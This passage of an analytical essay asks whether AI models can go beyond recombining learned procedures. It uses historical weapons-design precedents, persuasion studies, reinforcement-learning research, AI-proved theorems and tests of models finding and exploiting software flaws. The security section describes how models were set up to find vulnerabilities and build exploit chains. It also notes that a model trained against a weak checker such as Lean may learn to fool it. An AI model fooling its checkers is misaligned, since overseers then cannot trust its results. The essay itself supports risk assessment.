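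Ralph DiGiacomo, Joel Kremer and Dhiraj Shah at Albany Medical College later gave 32 patients with Raynaud's capsules of fish oil or olive oil. *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989) reports that the median time before cold set off an attack rose from 31 to 47 minutes after six weeks in the fish-oil group. Among patients with Raynaud's alone, five of 11 on fish oil stopped having attacks in the test, against one of nine on olive oil. Patients whose Raynaud's came with another disease did not benefit. Swanson (1989), in *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources of New Knowledge*, took the trial as support for the method, which seems fair, though the trial was small and the benefit partial.

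Fish oil changes the blood, and such changes may help these patients. That inference was easy, but noticing which two sets of articles to compare was hard. Ten thousand medical topics make nearly 50 million pairs, and no person can read enough to compare them. A language model has at least seen text on most of the topics, but it can't replace the trial, which took 17 weeks and needed patients.

The Nth Country Experiment is a more alarming precedent. In 1964 the Lawrence Livermore laboratory in California began testing whether a country with few resources could design a nuclear weapon from public information. It gave the task to two recent physics PhDs and added a third the next year. They could use open literature and unclassified computing help. According to documents published by the National Security Archive (2025), managers let them communicate with the supervising committee only in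 writing, so that no one's reactions could give them hints. The laboratory expected the work to take a year, but it took three. In 1967 the physicists presented what they considered a credible design. James Frank, a veteran weapons designer at the laboratory, told them it would have produced an explosion roughly the size of the one at Hiroshima.

It is less certain than people often assume that the design would have worked. Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining the Nth Country Experiment*, pointed out that censors had removed the parts of the report that would settle the question. In the fragments that survive, two reviewers at the laboratory wrote that confidence in the expected yield seemed unwarranted. Wellerstein concluded that there was no evidence of success. Documents released since then count in favour of the design, including an introduction in which Frank says the experiment succeeded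 and a State Department notice that describes the design as workable. But nobody built it, and the details are still secret.

Even if the design was sound, the experiment supports only part of the critic's case. Frank suggested that not just any three physicists could have done it, since these three were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. They also knew that a bomb was possible, which scientists in the Second World War did not. Building the bomb would also have required nuclear material. The report estimated that a plant to produce it would cost about $60 million and need several hundred staff, and the National Security Archive still considers access to this material the biggest barrier to the spread of nuclear weapons. A capable enough model could do the three physicists' design work, but it could not replace the plant.

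In 1979 the US government sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on the principle of the hydrogen bomb. Its author, Howard Morland, was a freelance writer who had taken only a few undergraduate science courses. He had spent six months working out the principle from published sources, interviews and visits to weapons facilities. The government argued that information from the public domain could become dangerous once somebody drew it together.

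The judge, Warren (1979), in *United States v. Progressive, Inc*, sided with the government and temporarily blocked publication. The ruling is only partly about recombination, since Warren also found concepts in the article that did not appear in the public record. But two of Warren's points bear on language models. First, someone who assembles public facts needs enough expertise to tell which are relevant, which is the problem of useless combinations again. Second, a text can be dangerous without being a set of instructions. Warren thought that only a country with a large industry could build a hydrogen bomb, but that the article might give a medium-sized country "a ticket to by-pass blind alleys". Warren also recalled that in the 1930s a French team had left an elementary idea out of an equation and that no physicist noticed for about a year.

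While the case was on appeal, a newspaper printed a letter from Chuck Hansen, a computer programmer, describing a cruder design that he had worked out from public sources without seeing Morland's. The government then dropped the case, and the article became The Progressive's November 1979 cover story, according to the magazine.

Both amateurs got further than officials had thought possible, at least on paper. Neither came close to having a weapon, so the case is better evidence that recombination can save time than that it can cause a catastrophe by itself. How much the saved time matters depends on who is using it.

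### Ordinary persuasion, done very fast

Persuasion is a present-day example, and it requires no physical materials. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) describes experiments in which AI systems and people tried to change strangers' minds in typed conversations. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after chats that lasted a median of 14 minutes. The researchers compared the change in ratings with that of people who had chatted with an AI about something non-political.

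The human persuaders included 87 winners from a tournament of 1,154 ordinary people, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. They moved opinion by 8.3 points. The AI moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did and 5.6 points more than the tournament winners did. In another experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for the charity Save the Children.

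The AI persuaded people by giving them a lot of information, which every debater knows how to do. But the debaters took about 95 seconds to write a reply of 54 words, while the AI answered almost at once with an average of 294 words. The researchers let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. These debaters then made 54% more checkable claims per conversation, but did not become significantly more persuasive.

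When the researchers also slowed the AI to a debater's pace and limited it to about 50 words per message, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

This is a very clear demonstration of step 3. Nothing suggests that the AI found a new form of rhetoric, and it didn't need one to beat the best people available, because it could do something familiar much faster. Even when slowed down, it tied with some of the best debaters in the world.

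LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views, new study finds* (2025) describes earlier experiments in which arguments packed with information persuaded best. The most persuasive arguments also tended to be the least accurate, which would matter less to a swindler than to an honest campaigner.

It's less clear how much harm chatbot persuasion does outside an experiment. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found in two experiments with 19,145 people that chatbots changed political views more than standard campaign advertisements did. But people see advertisements without asking to, whereas someone has to get them to talk to a chatbot. The researcher David Rand calls this a high bar in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026).

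If Rand is right, mass manipulation of voters seems a smaller worry than harms in which the target is already talking to the persuader, such as fraud. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the supply of human workers has so far limited scams and disinformation, and a model removes that limit.

### Does raising the floor matter?

A common objection is that language models only make the least skilled people more capable. Encyclopedias, public schools and the internet also made malicious people more capable, and almost nobody thinks they were a mistake. On this view, a model is a convenient way to find what people have already written, and the good done by the many who use it well will outweigh the harm done by the few who don't.

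The comparison with an encyclopedia is weakest where the model does the work itself. An encyclopedia can explain how a confidence trick works, but the reader still has to write the messages, keep the lies consistent and answer the victim at any hour. A model can do all of that. It can also do much of what a tutor does and a book can't, such as explaining a step in different words or looking at a failed attempt and suggesting what went wrong.

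AI can also greatly increase risk by giving existing skills to more people, even if the most skilled people become no more dangerous. Suppose, for illustration, that one person in ten million wants to commit some atrocity, one in ten thousand has the skill, and the two are unrelated. Among eight billion people, 800 want to commit it, but the expected number who also have the skill is only 0.08. If a model gives the skill to one person in a hundred, the expected number rises to 8, and the risk is a hundred times greater.

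The real figures are unknown, and the two traits are probably related. If people who badly want to do harm spend years learning how, a model adds less than this calculation implies. The calculation also assumes that the obstacle is a lack of skill. Where the obstacle is a rare material, as in the Nth Country Experiment, giving more people the knowledge changes little. Uplift trials are meant to measure how much skill people gain from a model.

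Good users of a model may not outweigh bad ones, even if a thousand people ask how to prevent an attack for every one who asks how to commit it. Suppose that defences stop 99% of attempts. With ten attempts a year, one succeeds about every ten years. If models increase the number of attempts to a thousand a year, about ten succeed every year, and defenders would have to stop 99.99% to get back to the old rate. They might manage it, since they have the same models and usually more money. It depends on whether one good defence protects many people at once, as a software update can, or whether every possible victim has to be protected separately.

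Research on persuasion offers some evidence that defenders can gain too. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that in two experiments with 3,208 people, short warnings reduced the shift in people's views by about 2 points. Without a warning, views shifted by about 8 points on average, though that figure is uncertain. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that disclosing a chatbot's intent to persuade reduced its effect by an estimated 2 points or more on each of the 60 political issues tested.

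These measures are cheap but leave much of the effect in place. Disclosure also requires the operator to be honest about the chatbot's purpose, which a company may be willing to do but a fraudster won't. Someone else, such as a school or a bank, can warn people, but the warning has to reach them before the fraudster does.

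## Whether current systems are limited to what they learned

Premise 1, that models only apply and recombine procedures they learned in training, may not hold for current systems. It is most plausible for a bare language model, which has only learned to predict text. Most models people use have also been trained with reinforcement learning, and some work with a checker that tests their attempts as they go.

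### Novel or good

In 2026 Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award for work on reinforcement learning, explained why he thinks generative models alone fall short. According to The Decoder's *Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science*, he begins with the fact that these models learn from examples and produce things that resemble them. In his view, the credit for good output usually belongs to the source material. Truly new output goes beyond that material, and if the user wanted a fact, people call the new part a hallucination.

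He thinks discovery takes variation (producing different candidates), evaluation (testing them) and selective retention (keeping what works and building on it). Evolution and science both work this way. A bare model is good at variation, since it will often answer the same question differently when asked twice. But it has no reliable way to tell which answer is better, so a good new idea can appear and then get lost.

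A checker can fix this without changing anything inside the model. Suppose a model has a probability p of writing a correct proof of some new theorem in one attempt. The chance that at least one of n independent attempts is correct is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each independent attempt has a 0.1% chance of producing a correct proof, the chance of getting at least one is 63% after a thousand attempts and 99.3% after five thousand. Without a checker, someone who asks for five thousand attempts gets five thousand plausible proofs and has to find the five or so that are correct. A proof assistant can pick those out automatically.

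Reinforcement learning retains successful methods by raising p, the probability that an attempt succeeds, so a problem that would have taken a billion attempts may now take a few thousand. Over many rounds, a model's methods could in principle become very different from those in the text it was first trained on.

Sutton accepts that some current systems can go beyond what they learned. He describes several as "capable of true creativity and true discovery", including AlphaGo, AlphaFold (which predicts protein structures), AlphaProof (which writes formal proofs) and Claude Code (Anthropic's programming agent). All of them get feedback from something other than text, such as the result of a game or a program's tests. His criticism applies only to models that don't evaluate their own output while they run.

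Sutton's claim about bare models is also debatable. GPT-4's successes with unfamiliar combinations of skills on the *Skill-Mix* test look novel and good. But they were rare, and someone had to grade the texts to find out which had worked, so Sutton could fairly take the result as support.

Reasoning models make the distinction even less clear, because they often detect a mistake while working through a problem and start again. If a model is better at recognising errors than at avoiding them, it can roughly check its own work, and by Sutton's account it should be able to make some discoveries without outside help.

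According to The Decoder, it is an open question whether evaluation works as well beyond games, programming and other tasks with clear tests. But those tasks are less special than they can seem. Fraud also has a clear test, because a swindler can see whether the victim pays.

### Adapting during the task

In 2024, Chollet thought that language models could only interpolate, but by 2025 he described the newer ones differently. The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling* reports that he saw 2024 as a turning point, when AI research moved to what he calls test-time adaptation. Older models stayed the same whatever the task, while a system with test-time adaptation changes its own state to suit the task, for instance by writing a small program or a chain of reasoning.

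François Chollet's evidence was his own ARC puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. People score above 95%. After several years of enormous growth in model size, GPT-4.5 still scored only about 10%. Then a specialised version of OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, matched human performance. ARC puzzles suit reasoning models because the solver can partly check a proposed rule by testing whether it reproduces the example pairs.

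Chollet compares skill to driving on an existing road network and intelligence to building new roads. On the harder ARC-2 puzzles, which require the solver to combine familiar concepts in new ways, language models alone scored 0% in 2025 and o3 scored 1–2%. Newer reasoning models have since done far better, so these scores don't reflect what current systems can do.

At least for systems that adapt, the 2025 position no longer includes the retrieval limit, under which a model only reproduces or blends close matches to what it has seen. It may still include the composition limit, under which a model can chain learned procedures but can't invent one. The system Chollet wants to build would assemble a program for each problem from a library of learned building blocks, which is composition. But it would also discover new building blocks and add them to the library, which would go beyond the composition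 limit.

### Adding abilities or sharpening them

If reinforcement learning only makes a model more consistent at what it could already do, premise 1 might still hold. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue and colleagues (2025) tested whether that is all it does by giving models many attempts at each problem and counting a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded.

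Models did better after reinforcement learning when they had one attempt at each problem, but the original models caught up or overtook them when both had many attempts. Suppose the original model solves a problem 2% of the time and the trained model solves it 50% of the time. The trained model is 25 times more likely to succeed on a single attempt, but the original model has a 98% chance of solving the problem at least once in 200 attempts. Suppose the original model also solves a second problem 2% of the time, but the trained model never does because training has made it settle on one approach. Given enough attempts, the original model would solve both problems and the trained model only the first.

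Yue and colleagues found that the range of problems a model could solve often narrowed during training, and that the original model could already produce the trained model's lines of reasoning. They concluded that the original model sets the upper bound, and that six popular training methods all remained far below it. Distillation, in which one model learns from a stronger model's output, did add new patterns of reasoning.

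This is good evidence about those training methods in 2025, but weaker evidence of a general limit. A language model gives almost any text some probability above zero, so in that sense it could already write a proof of any theorem. Training that raises the probability of a proof from one in fifty to one in two is sharpening an ability the model already had. If training could raise it from one in 10³⁰ to one in two, it would be odd to say that the model had the ability all along.

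Reinforcement learning can't directly teach a model to solve problems it always fails, because it has nothing to reward until an attempt succeeds. It might get there gradually through a curriculum, which starts with problems the model sometimes solves and moves on to harder ones as it improves. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues the opposite of Yue and colleagues on this basis.

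### Learning to combine skills

Other researchers have tested the composition limit directly by asking whether a model that knows two functions, f and g, can learn to compute f(g(x)). A model could know both functions and still be unable to chain them.

Sun and colleagues, whose counting puzzle separates a slow method from a shortcut, used reinforcement learning on problems generated from templates and then tested the models in three ways:

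- *Exploring.* The models got harder versions of problems they had trained on. They improved noticeably.
- *Composing.* The models trained on two skills separately, with no example that needed both, and then got problems that did. They often scored above 69% on each skill alone, but nearly always failed to put the two together. The exceptions were skills that were conceptually close.
- *Changing methods.* The models got problems where the familiar method fails or is hopelessly slow, so they needed a different one. Accuracy stayed near zero in most settings.

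A model that could chain its procedures freely would have passed the second test, so these models did not reach even the composition limit.

Yuan, Chen and colleagues got a more positive result in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2026). They defined a skill as predicting what a function does to a string of letters. For example, if g doubles every letter and f reverses the string, f(g(cat)) is "ttaacc". Their model learned the individual functions first. Reinforcement learning on some combinations then enabled it to handle new ones, including chains of more than two functions.

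The two results are compatible if composing is a skill that a model has to practise. Sun and colleagues rewarded the separate skills, while Yuan and colleagues rewarded combinations. The experiments in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) support this explanation. Training on composed tasks also improved the separate skills, but training on separate skills was not always enough for composed tasks. For example, an agent may know how to look up the weather, search a database and edit a calendar, and still need practice at using the result of one step to choose the next.

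It is less clear whether reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills it has only learned separately. In *Select and Improve* (2026), researchers used arithmetic that wraps round like the hours on a clock. On a clock with seven hours, the rule 3x + 2 turns 4 into 0, because 14 is exactly two turns. The model had to solve chains of these problems, computing a rule's output or working backwards to its input, and using each answer in the next part. Reinforcement learning made the model much better at chains of three to five parts if its fine-tuning had included some two-part chains. Otherwise it didn't help at all, even though the model could already do the individual parts. The researchers acknowledge that this is in tension with what Yuan and colleagues found. One possible explanation is that a model that almost never completes a chain of three gets almost no rewards to learn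 from.

This matters less for real systems, whose training data is full of examples of people combining steps. The method also works on ordinary models at a larger scale. In *Composition-RL* (2026), researchers joined pairs of existing problems so that the second needed the answer to the first, trained on these pairs and tested on chains of three. They compared the results with those of models that had trained only on the original problems, averaging accuracy over eight attempts:

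| Size of model (billions of weights) | Trained on original problems | Trained on pairs as well |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40% | 69% |
| 8 | 46% | 74% |
| 14 | 70% | 80% |
| 30 | 58% | 78% |

Some kinds of combination remain harder than others. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, used the game Countdown, in which a player has to reach a target using a given set of numbers. They represented each solution as a tree, with each smaller calculation as a branch. After reinforcement learning, models could use more numbers than they had practised with and build trees of unfamiliar shapes. The models learned balanced solutions such as (3 + 5) × (7 − 2) before deeply nested ones, and continued to struggle with solutions that nest to the right, such as 50 − (6 × (4 + 3)), where the model has to write 50 before the calculation it will subtract.

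The chaining can also happen outside the model. A harness is an ordinary program that calls a model and passes results from one call to the next, and *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (2026) proposes that harnesses can combine a model's skills. So a model that can't combine two skills by itself may still be part of a system that can.

The experiments rule out the retrieval limit for models trained this way, because no stored example matches a chain of functions that the researchers made up. They don't rule out the composition limit, and the models failed the only direct test of it, the third one in OMEGA. But these were all small models doing artificial tasks, and the best systems have since done much harder things.

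### Theorems nobody had proved

Famous open problems make a good test because the training data can't contain solutions nobody has found. In 2026, AI systems solved many of these problems, and some of the answers contradicted what most experts had written.

One example is the exponential time hypothesis, which concerns deciding whether some choice of true and false for a logical formula's variables makes the formula true. The hypothesis was that the number of steps this takes in the worst case grows exponentially with the number of variables. 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题*, reports that hundreds of papers had taken it as their starting point. In October, OpenAI's system proved it false, and the proof passed a check in the proof assistant Lean.

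Matrix multiplication is another example. The method taught in schools takes about n³ multiplications to multiply two n × n tables of numbers. In the late 1960s Volker Strassen reduced the exponent from 3 to about 2.81, and researchers later lowered it further. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson recalls colleagues who were extremely confident that the true exponent was 2. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, Aaronson (2026) describes OpenAI's proof in November that it is exactly 9/4. He was most surprised that the AI could prove that no faster method exists, which he had never expected to be much easier than the P versus NP problem.

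The fast Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into its frequencies, takes about n log n steps for n data points. Researchers had used it for sixty years without beating that rate. OpenAI's October algorithms beat it by a very small margin, and in November the company's models proved that about n√(log n) operations are both enough and necessary in the standard model of such calculations. For a million data points, this replaces a factor of about 20 with one of about 4.5, though the real saving also depends on constants that these formulas omit.

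A model under the retrieval limit would have repeated the consensus or blended several versions of it. These results therefore rule out that limit for the best systems about as firmly as any results could. No result could contradict the objection that the answers must have been in the data somewhere.

### What the checkers did

Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, noted on 20 November that no AI result with a Lean certificate had yet needed retraction, while several without one had. This is roughly what Sutton's account would predict. The models produce a lot of wrong mathematics as well as right, and people can use the checker to tell them apart.

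A proof of the Riemann hypothesis would be an extreme case. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns how evenly the prime numbers are spread. If each whole number x had a probability of 1/ln(x) of being prime, one would expect about 78,630 primes up to a million. There are actually 78,498, so the estimate is off by about 130. The hypothesis implies that this error never grows much faster than the square root of the range, which is 1,000 for a range of a million.

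Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean code, which Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, thinks is probably more Lean code than people have ever written. Within a day, mathematicians outside Anthropic had checked it with several independent programs. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, explains that they also confirmed that the code states the real hypothesis and doesn't exploit a loophole in the software.

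Alpöge also posted a short outline in English. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* quotes an expert who thought it read as though "written by an insane person" and took it seriously only because of the Lean code. Without a checker, mathematicians might have dismissed a correct proof of one of the most famous problems in their field.

Aaronson points out that past bugs in Lean's core allowed proofs that 0 = 1, and he thinks a sufficiently motivated AI could exploit such flaws. Checking the same proof with several programs makes this much less likely. But a system trained against a weak checker may learn to fool it, and most tasks outside mathematics have weaker checkers than Lean.

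### Known tools or new ones

A proof can be new even if every technique in it is old, so these results don't by themselves refute the composition limit. To tell whether they do, one needs to know which techniques the proofs use, and specialists have only begun to work that out.

The best-understood example is the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which Aaronson and Andris Ambainis posed in the late 2000s. It concerns polynomials whose variables are all 0 or 1 and whose value always lies between 0 and 1. A variable's influence is how much the value changes, on average, when that variable flips. The conjecture says that unless the polynomial is nearly constant, at least one variable must have substantial influence, by an amount that depends on the polynomial's degree d and not on the number of variables.

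Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, explains why this matters for quantum computing. Such a polynomial can describe the chance that a quantum computer answers yes, depending on the data it reads. An ordinary computer can imitate the quantum computer by repeatedly reading whichever piece of data is then most influential, until nothing left matters much. If an influential variable always exists, this takes few readings. So on most random inputs, a quantum computer can't answer yes-or-no questions by reading exponentially less data than an ordinary computer needs.

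PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) describes how the startup Physical Superintelligence found the proof with its own research system, running a non-public Anthropic model. The proof shows that some variable has an influence of at least about 1/d⁶. Four computer scientists then worked through it in *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture* (Blanc, Docter and colleagues, 2026), which organises the proof into four main steps and connects each one to earlier research. For instance, it relates a central step to Reimer's butterfly lemma, a known result in combinatorics. Aaronson thinks people would very likely have proved the conjecture given some more years. The proof looks like a brilliant combination of ideas close to ones that specialists already had, which fits a generous version of the composition limit.

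The Riemann proof may be similar. In March, the mathematician Terence Tao said that such a problem would need either a new type of mathematics or a connection between previously unconnected areas. Zador's *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* reports that mathematicians have so far found no new type of mathematics in the proof.

The argument is based on one that Sergei Stepanov used for function fields, a simpler relative of the ordinary whole numbers. Stepanov's method uses functions that are zero several times over at the same point, and whole numbers have no obvious equivalent. Alpöge and Claude found a substitute in theta lifts, an established way of turning one highly symmetric function into another. They chained together about √x lifts for primes up to x. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) also lists other existing tools, such as Galois representations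 and the Mellin transform. The connection and the willingness to use such a long chain seem to be new.

Zador, a neuroscientist, compared five Lean proofs by automatically sorting their steps into 35 fields of mathematics. The Riemann proof had steps in 12 fields, and 29% of the links between its steps crossed between fields. Both figures were higher than for any of the other four proofs, which included Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The figures are rough because the sorting relied partly on file names, but they fit mathematicians' description of AI proofs as drawing on more areas than human proofs do.

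It is hard to draw a firm conclusion from this proof. Quanta Magazine reports that, unlike other recent AI results, it seems to have needed the expertise of the person guiding the model. Also, nobody yet understands the proof. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

The best evidence against the composition limit comes from two other results. The first is a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that even finding an approximate answer is hard for many optimisation problems. OpenAI's models produced the proof, which was among hundreds of results released on 6 October. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for much of her career, read it that evening. Her husband, Aaronson (2026), reports in *The Mathocalypse* that she found it unclear and thought it could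 have been written on psychedelics, but also said that it invents a completely new and bizarre code. A code here is a way of writing information with enough redundancy that a reader can detect errors from a small sample. Inventing such a code is much closer to creating a tool than to applying an existing one.

The other is the local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge posed in 1991. Roughly, it is the claim that waves can focus very sharply only for brief moments. Larry Guth, Hong Wang and Ruixiang Zhang proved it in two dimensions in 2019, and OpenAI's models have now proved it in all dimensions. 杨 reports that the key was a newly constructed auxiliary equation. Mathematicians often introduce an extra equation to help with a proof, but someone still has to find one that works.

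Neither case is conclusive. Moshkovitz was reacting on the day of the release, and the description of the auxiliary equation relies on OpenAI's own account. If specialists later trace the code or the equation to an earlier paper, the composition limit will look more plausible. May's disproof of the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart, is a precedent. The mathematician Timothy Gowers said OpenAI's model had used some highly non-trivial human mathematics, though he thought no human should get credit for the solution.

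### How much of the limit is left

As with the counting puzzle, the composition limit excludes nothing if any small step counts as a procedure. Every Lean proof, for example, reduces to small logical steps of a few fixed types. If a procedure is a named technique that a specialist would recognise, the Aaronson-Ambainis proof and perhaps the Riemann proof stay within the limit, but the Unique Games code and the auxiliary equation appear to break it. No definition of "procedure" seems to make the limit both true of the best current systems and strict enough to rule out much.

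All of these results are consistent with the human-ability limit, the idea that a model can't gain kinds of ability that the writers of its training text lacked, because people also prove theorems and invent codes. A person may even have proved the Riemann hypothesis independently. Mathematicians are checking a 900-page draft proof that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI and had shared with colleagues months earlier.

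But that limit didn't help people predict what would happen. Tao guessed in October that humans and AIs together might make further progress on the Riemann hypothesis around 2050, and the proof came five weeks later.

Mathematics could still be a special case. Williams suggests that the intelligence that solves its hardest problems may not carry over to tasks like planning a wedding. If Sutton is right, gains should be largest where results can be checked quickly, easily and reliably. Software ranks just after mathematics on that measure, because anyone can run a program and see what it does.

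## Computer security: known techniques and unknown flaws

Computer security is the clearest test of premise 2, that severe harm requires more than learned procedures. Security researchers publish their methods in great detail, so a model has plenty of procedures to learn. But an attacker also needs a flaw that the target hasn't fixed, and nobody has written about the most valuable flaws.

A zero-day is a flaw that the developers don't know about, so called because they have had no days to fix it. An exploit is the code or input that takes advantage of a flaw, for instance to take over the computer. Most important software has several layers of defence, and a single flaw rarely gets an attacker through all of them. Attackers therefore combine several flaws into an exploit chain, so a flaw that is of little use alone can become useful alongside others.

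### What Mythos Preview found

In April 2026, Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview and gave it only to selected organisations, so that they could start fixing their software before others had a similar tool. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company tested it. The researchers put the model in an isolated environment with a program and its source code, and gave it a paragraph that amounted to "Please find a security vulnerability in this program." The model read the code, guessed where a flaw might be and ran the program to check. The researchers ran many copies and assigned each a different file, starting with the files the model had rated most likely to contain flaws. Another copy then judged whether each reported flaw was real and important enough to pursue.

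The oldest flaw the model found was a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. It would have let an outsider crash any OpenBSD machine that accepts ordinary internet connections. The flaw involved two small mistakes. One was normally harmless, and the other seemed impossible to trigger unless someone noticed what the first allowed. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 in total and produced several dozen other findings. The run that found the old flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run that would be.

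The team also tested whether the model could write exploits. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found flaws in the part of the Firefox browser that runs JavaScript, the language of interactive web pages. Opus 4.6 turned those flaws into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview did so 181 times. These exploits wouldn't have worked on an ordinary user's browser, because the test left out the sandbox that normally confines a web page's code, and Firefox's developers had already fixed the flaws. But with no help after the first request, Mythos Preview also found a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system and wrote an exploit that gives an outsider full control of a server with all its defences on.

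According to Carlini and colleagues, Anthropic did not explicitly train the model to do any of this. They say the ability came from general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy, which also made the model better at fixing flaws. If so, a company that makes a model better at programming also makes it better at hacking, even if it doesn't intend to.

Nobody had written about the OpenBSD flaw, so the model cannot have remembered it. It may, however, remember flaws that are already public. When the researchers asked for exploits of known flaws in Linux, the model sometimes referred to published walkthroughs.

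But Carlini and colleagues write that the model's exploits relied on well-understood methods, although the flaws and some of the ways it chained them were new. They don't find this comforting, since most human attackers don't invent techniques either. Premise 2 looks false here because, even under the composition limit, a model could chain known techniques to break into a computer through a flaw that nobody knew about.

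### Testing one link at a time

Recombination works well in this field because an attacker can see immediately from a crash or a working exploit that an attempt succeeded. Standard tools can also detect when a program misuses its memory, even if the program doesn't crash. All 112 flaws that Opus 4.6 found and Anthropic reported to Firefox's developers were real.

An attacker can often test each step of an exploit separately too. Suppose an exploit takes five steps and a model gets each one right on one attempt in ten. If it can test only the finished exploit, it will need about 100,000 attempts on average. If it can test every step, it will need about ten attempts for each, or 50 in all.

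Lee and Brumley (2026), in *ExploitBench*, built a test around such steps. They took 41 flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser, and gave each model the flawed version and the official fix, so it didn't have to find the flaw. An automatic checker recorded how far the model got towards running code of its own choosing. The model could consult the checker as often as it liked, which allowed it to develop the parts of an exploit separately before joining them. The checker used random values that changed every time, so a model couldn't pass by copying an earlier answer. The table shows how many of the 41 flaws each model took to each stage, counting the best of three runs:

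| Model | Reached the flawed code | Triggered the flaw | Gained some control within the sandbox | Gained control beyond the sandbox | Ran its own code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 41 | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 41 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 41 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

GPT-5.5 did exploit one flaw to run its own code when it worked inside OpenAI's programming tool. The weaker models usually had turns left when they stalled, so more time alone probably wouldn't have helped. The test can't show whether they had the necessary skills but failed to combine them, or didn't know how to get past the sandbox.

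In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's researchers say they were most concerned by Mythos Preview's ability to turn flaws into partial exploits and then combine these into complete attacks. They also report its results on two other tests, including *ExploitGym* (2026), which has 898 known flaws. With standard defences off and a limit of two hours per flaw, Mythos Preview exploited 157, GPT-5.5 exploited 120 and Opus 4.6 exploited 15. In 69 other cases, Mythos Preview broke in through a different flaw from the one the researchers had assigned. Turning the defences on greatly reduced success rates, but not to zero.

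In the other test, Cheng and colleagues chose 12 programs that hold cryptocurrency. Thieves had robbed them after the models' training data ended, so no model could have read about the thefts. Only Mythos Preview exploited all 12, and it took $35 million in simulated money.

Some flaws give a much weaker signal. A login page that lets someone in without a password, for example, doesn't crash, because it is doing exactly what its code specifies. Carlini and colleagues say they can't confirm such flaws as reliably. The model still found many of them, apparently because it could work out what the code was supposed to do. So a clear checker helps a great deal, but the lack of one doesn't make a system safe.

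### Was any technique new?

Mozilla used an early version of Mythos Preview to look for flaws in Firefox and fixed 271 of them in a single release. Mozilla reports in *The zero-days are numbered* that it has found no category of flaw that people can find and the model can't, and that an elite human researcher could have found every flaw the model did. The number may exaggerate the achievement. SecurityWeek's *Claude Mythos Finds 271 Firefox Vulnerabilities* points out that the official list of more than 40 flaws in that release credits only three to Claude, so many of the 271 were probably less serious.

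Mozilla doubts that AI will ever find entirely new forms of flaw in software like Firefox, because people designed it in separate parts so that others could understand it. This resembles the human-ability limit, but it comes from the software being attacked rather than from the training text. The limit could loosen because, as Mozilla acknowledges, programs may become too complicated for people to understand as AI writes more of their code.

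The best candidate for a new technique comes from ExploitBench. Seunghyun Lee, who has reported more than 20 browser flaws, read the model's transcripts and thought it worked like a "fairly competent" researcher in the field, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 can develop real browser exploits*. The model also reproduced a flaw that people had failed to reproduce for more than a year.

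For another flaw, the published exploits worked only some of the time. Mythos Preview wrote one that worked almost every time, which matters because a real attacker may get only one chance. Cheng and colleagues quote Lee as saying that he and the person who wrote an earlier exploit had privately discussed the same plan but quickly dismissed it as too complex. He knew of no public information about the technique.

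So the model probably didn't copy it. Whether the model invented a procedure depends, again, on how much counts as one procedure. Two people had already thought of the plan, so it is at least within human ability.

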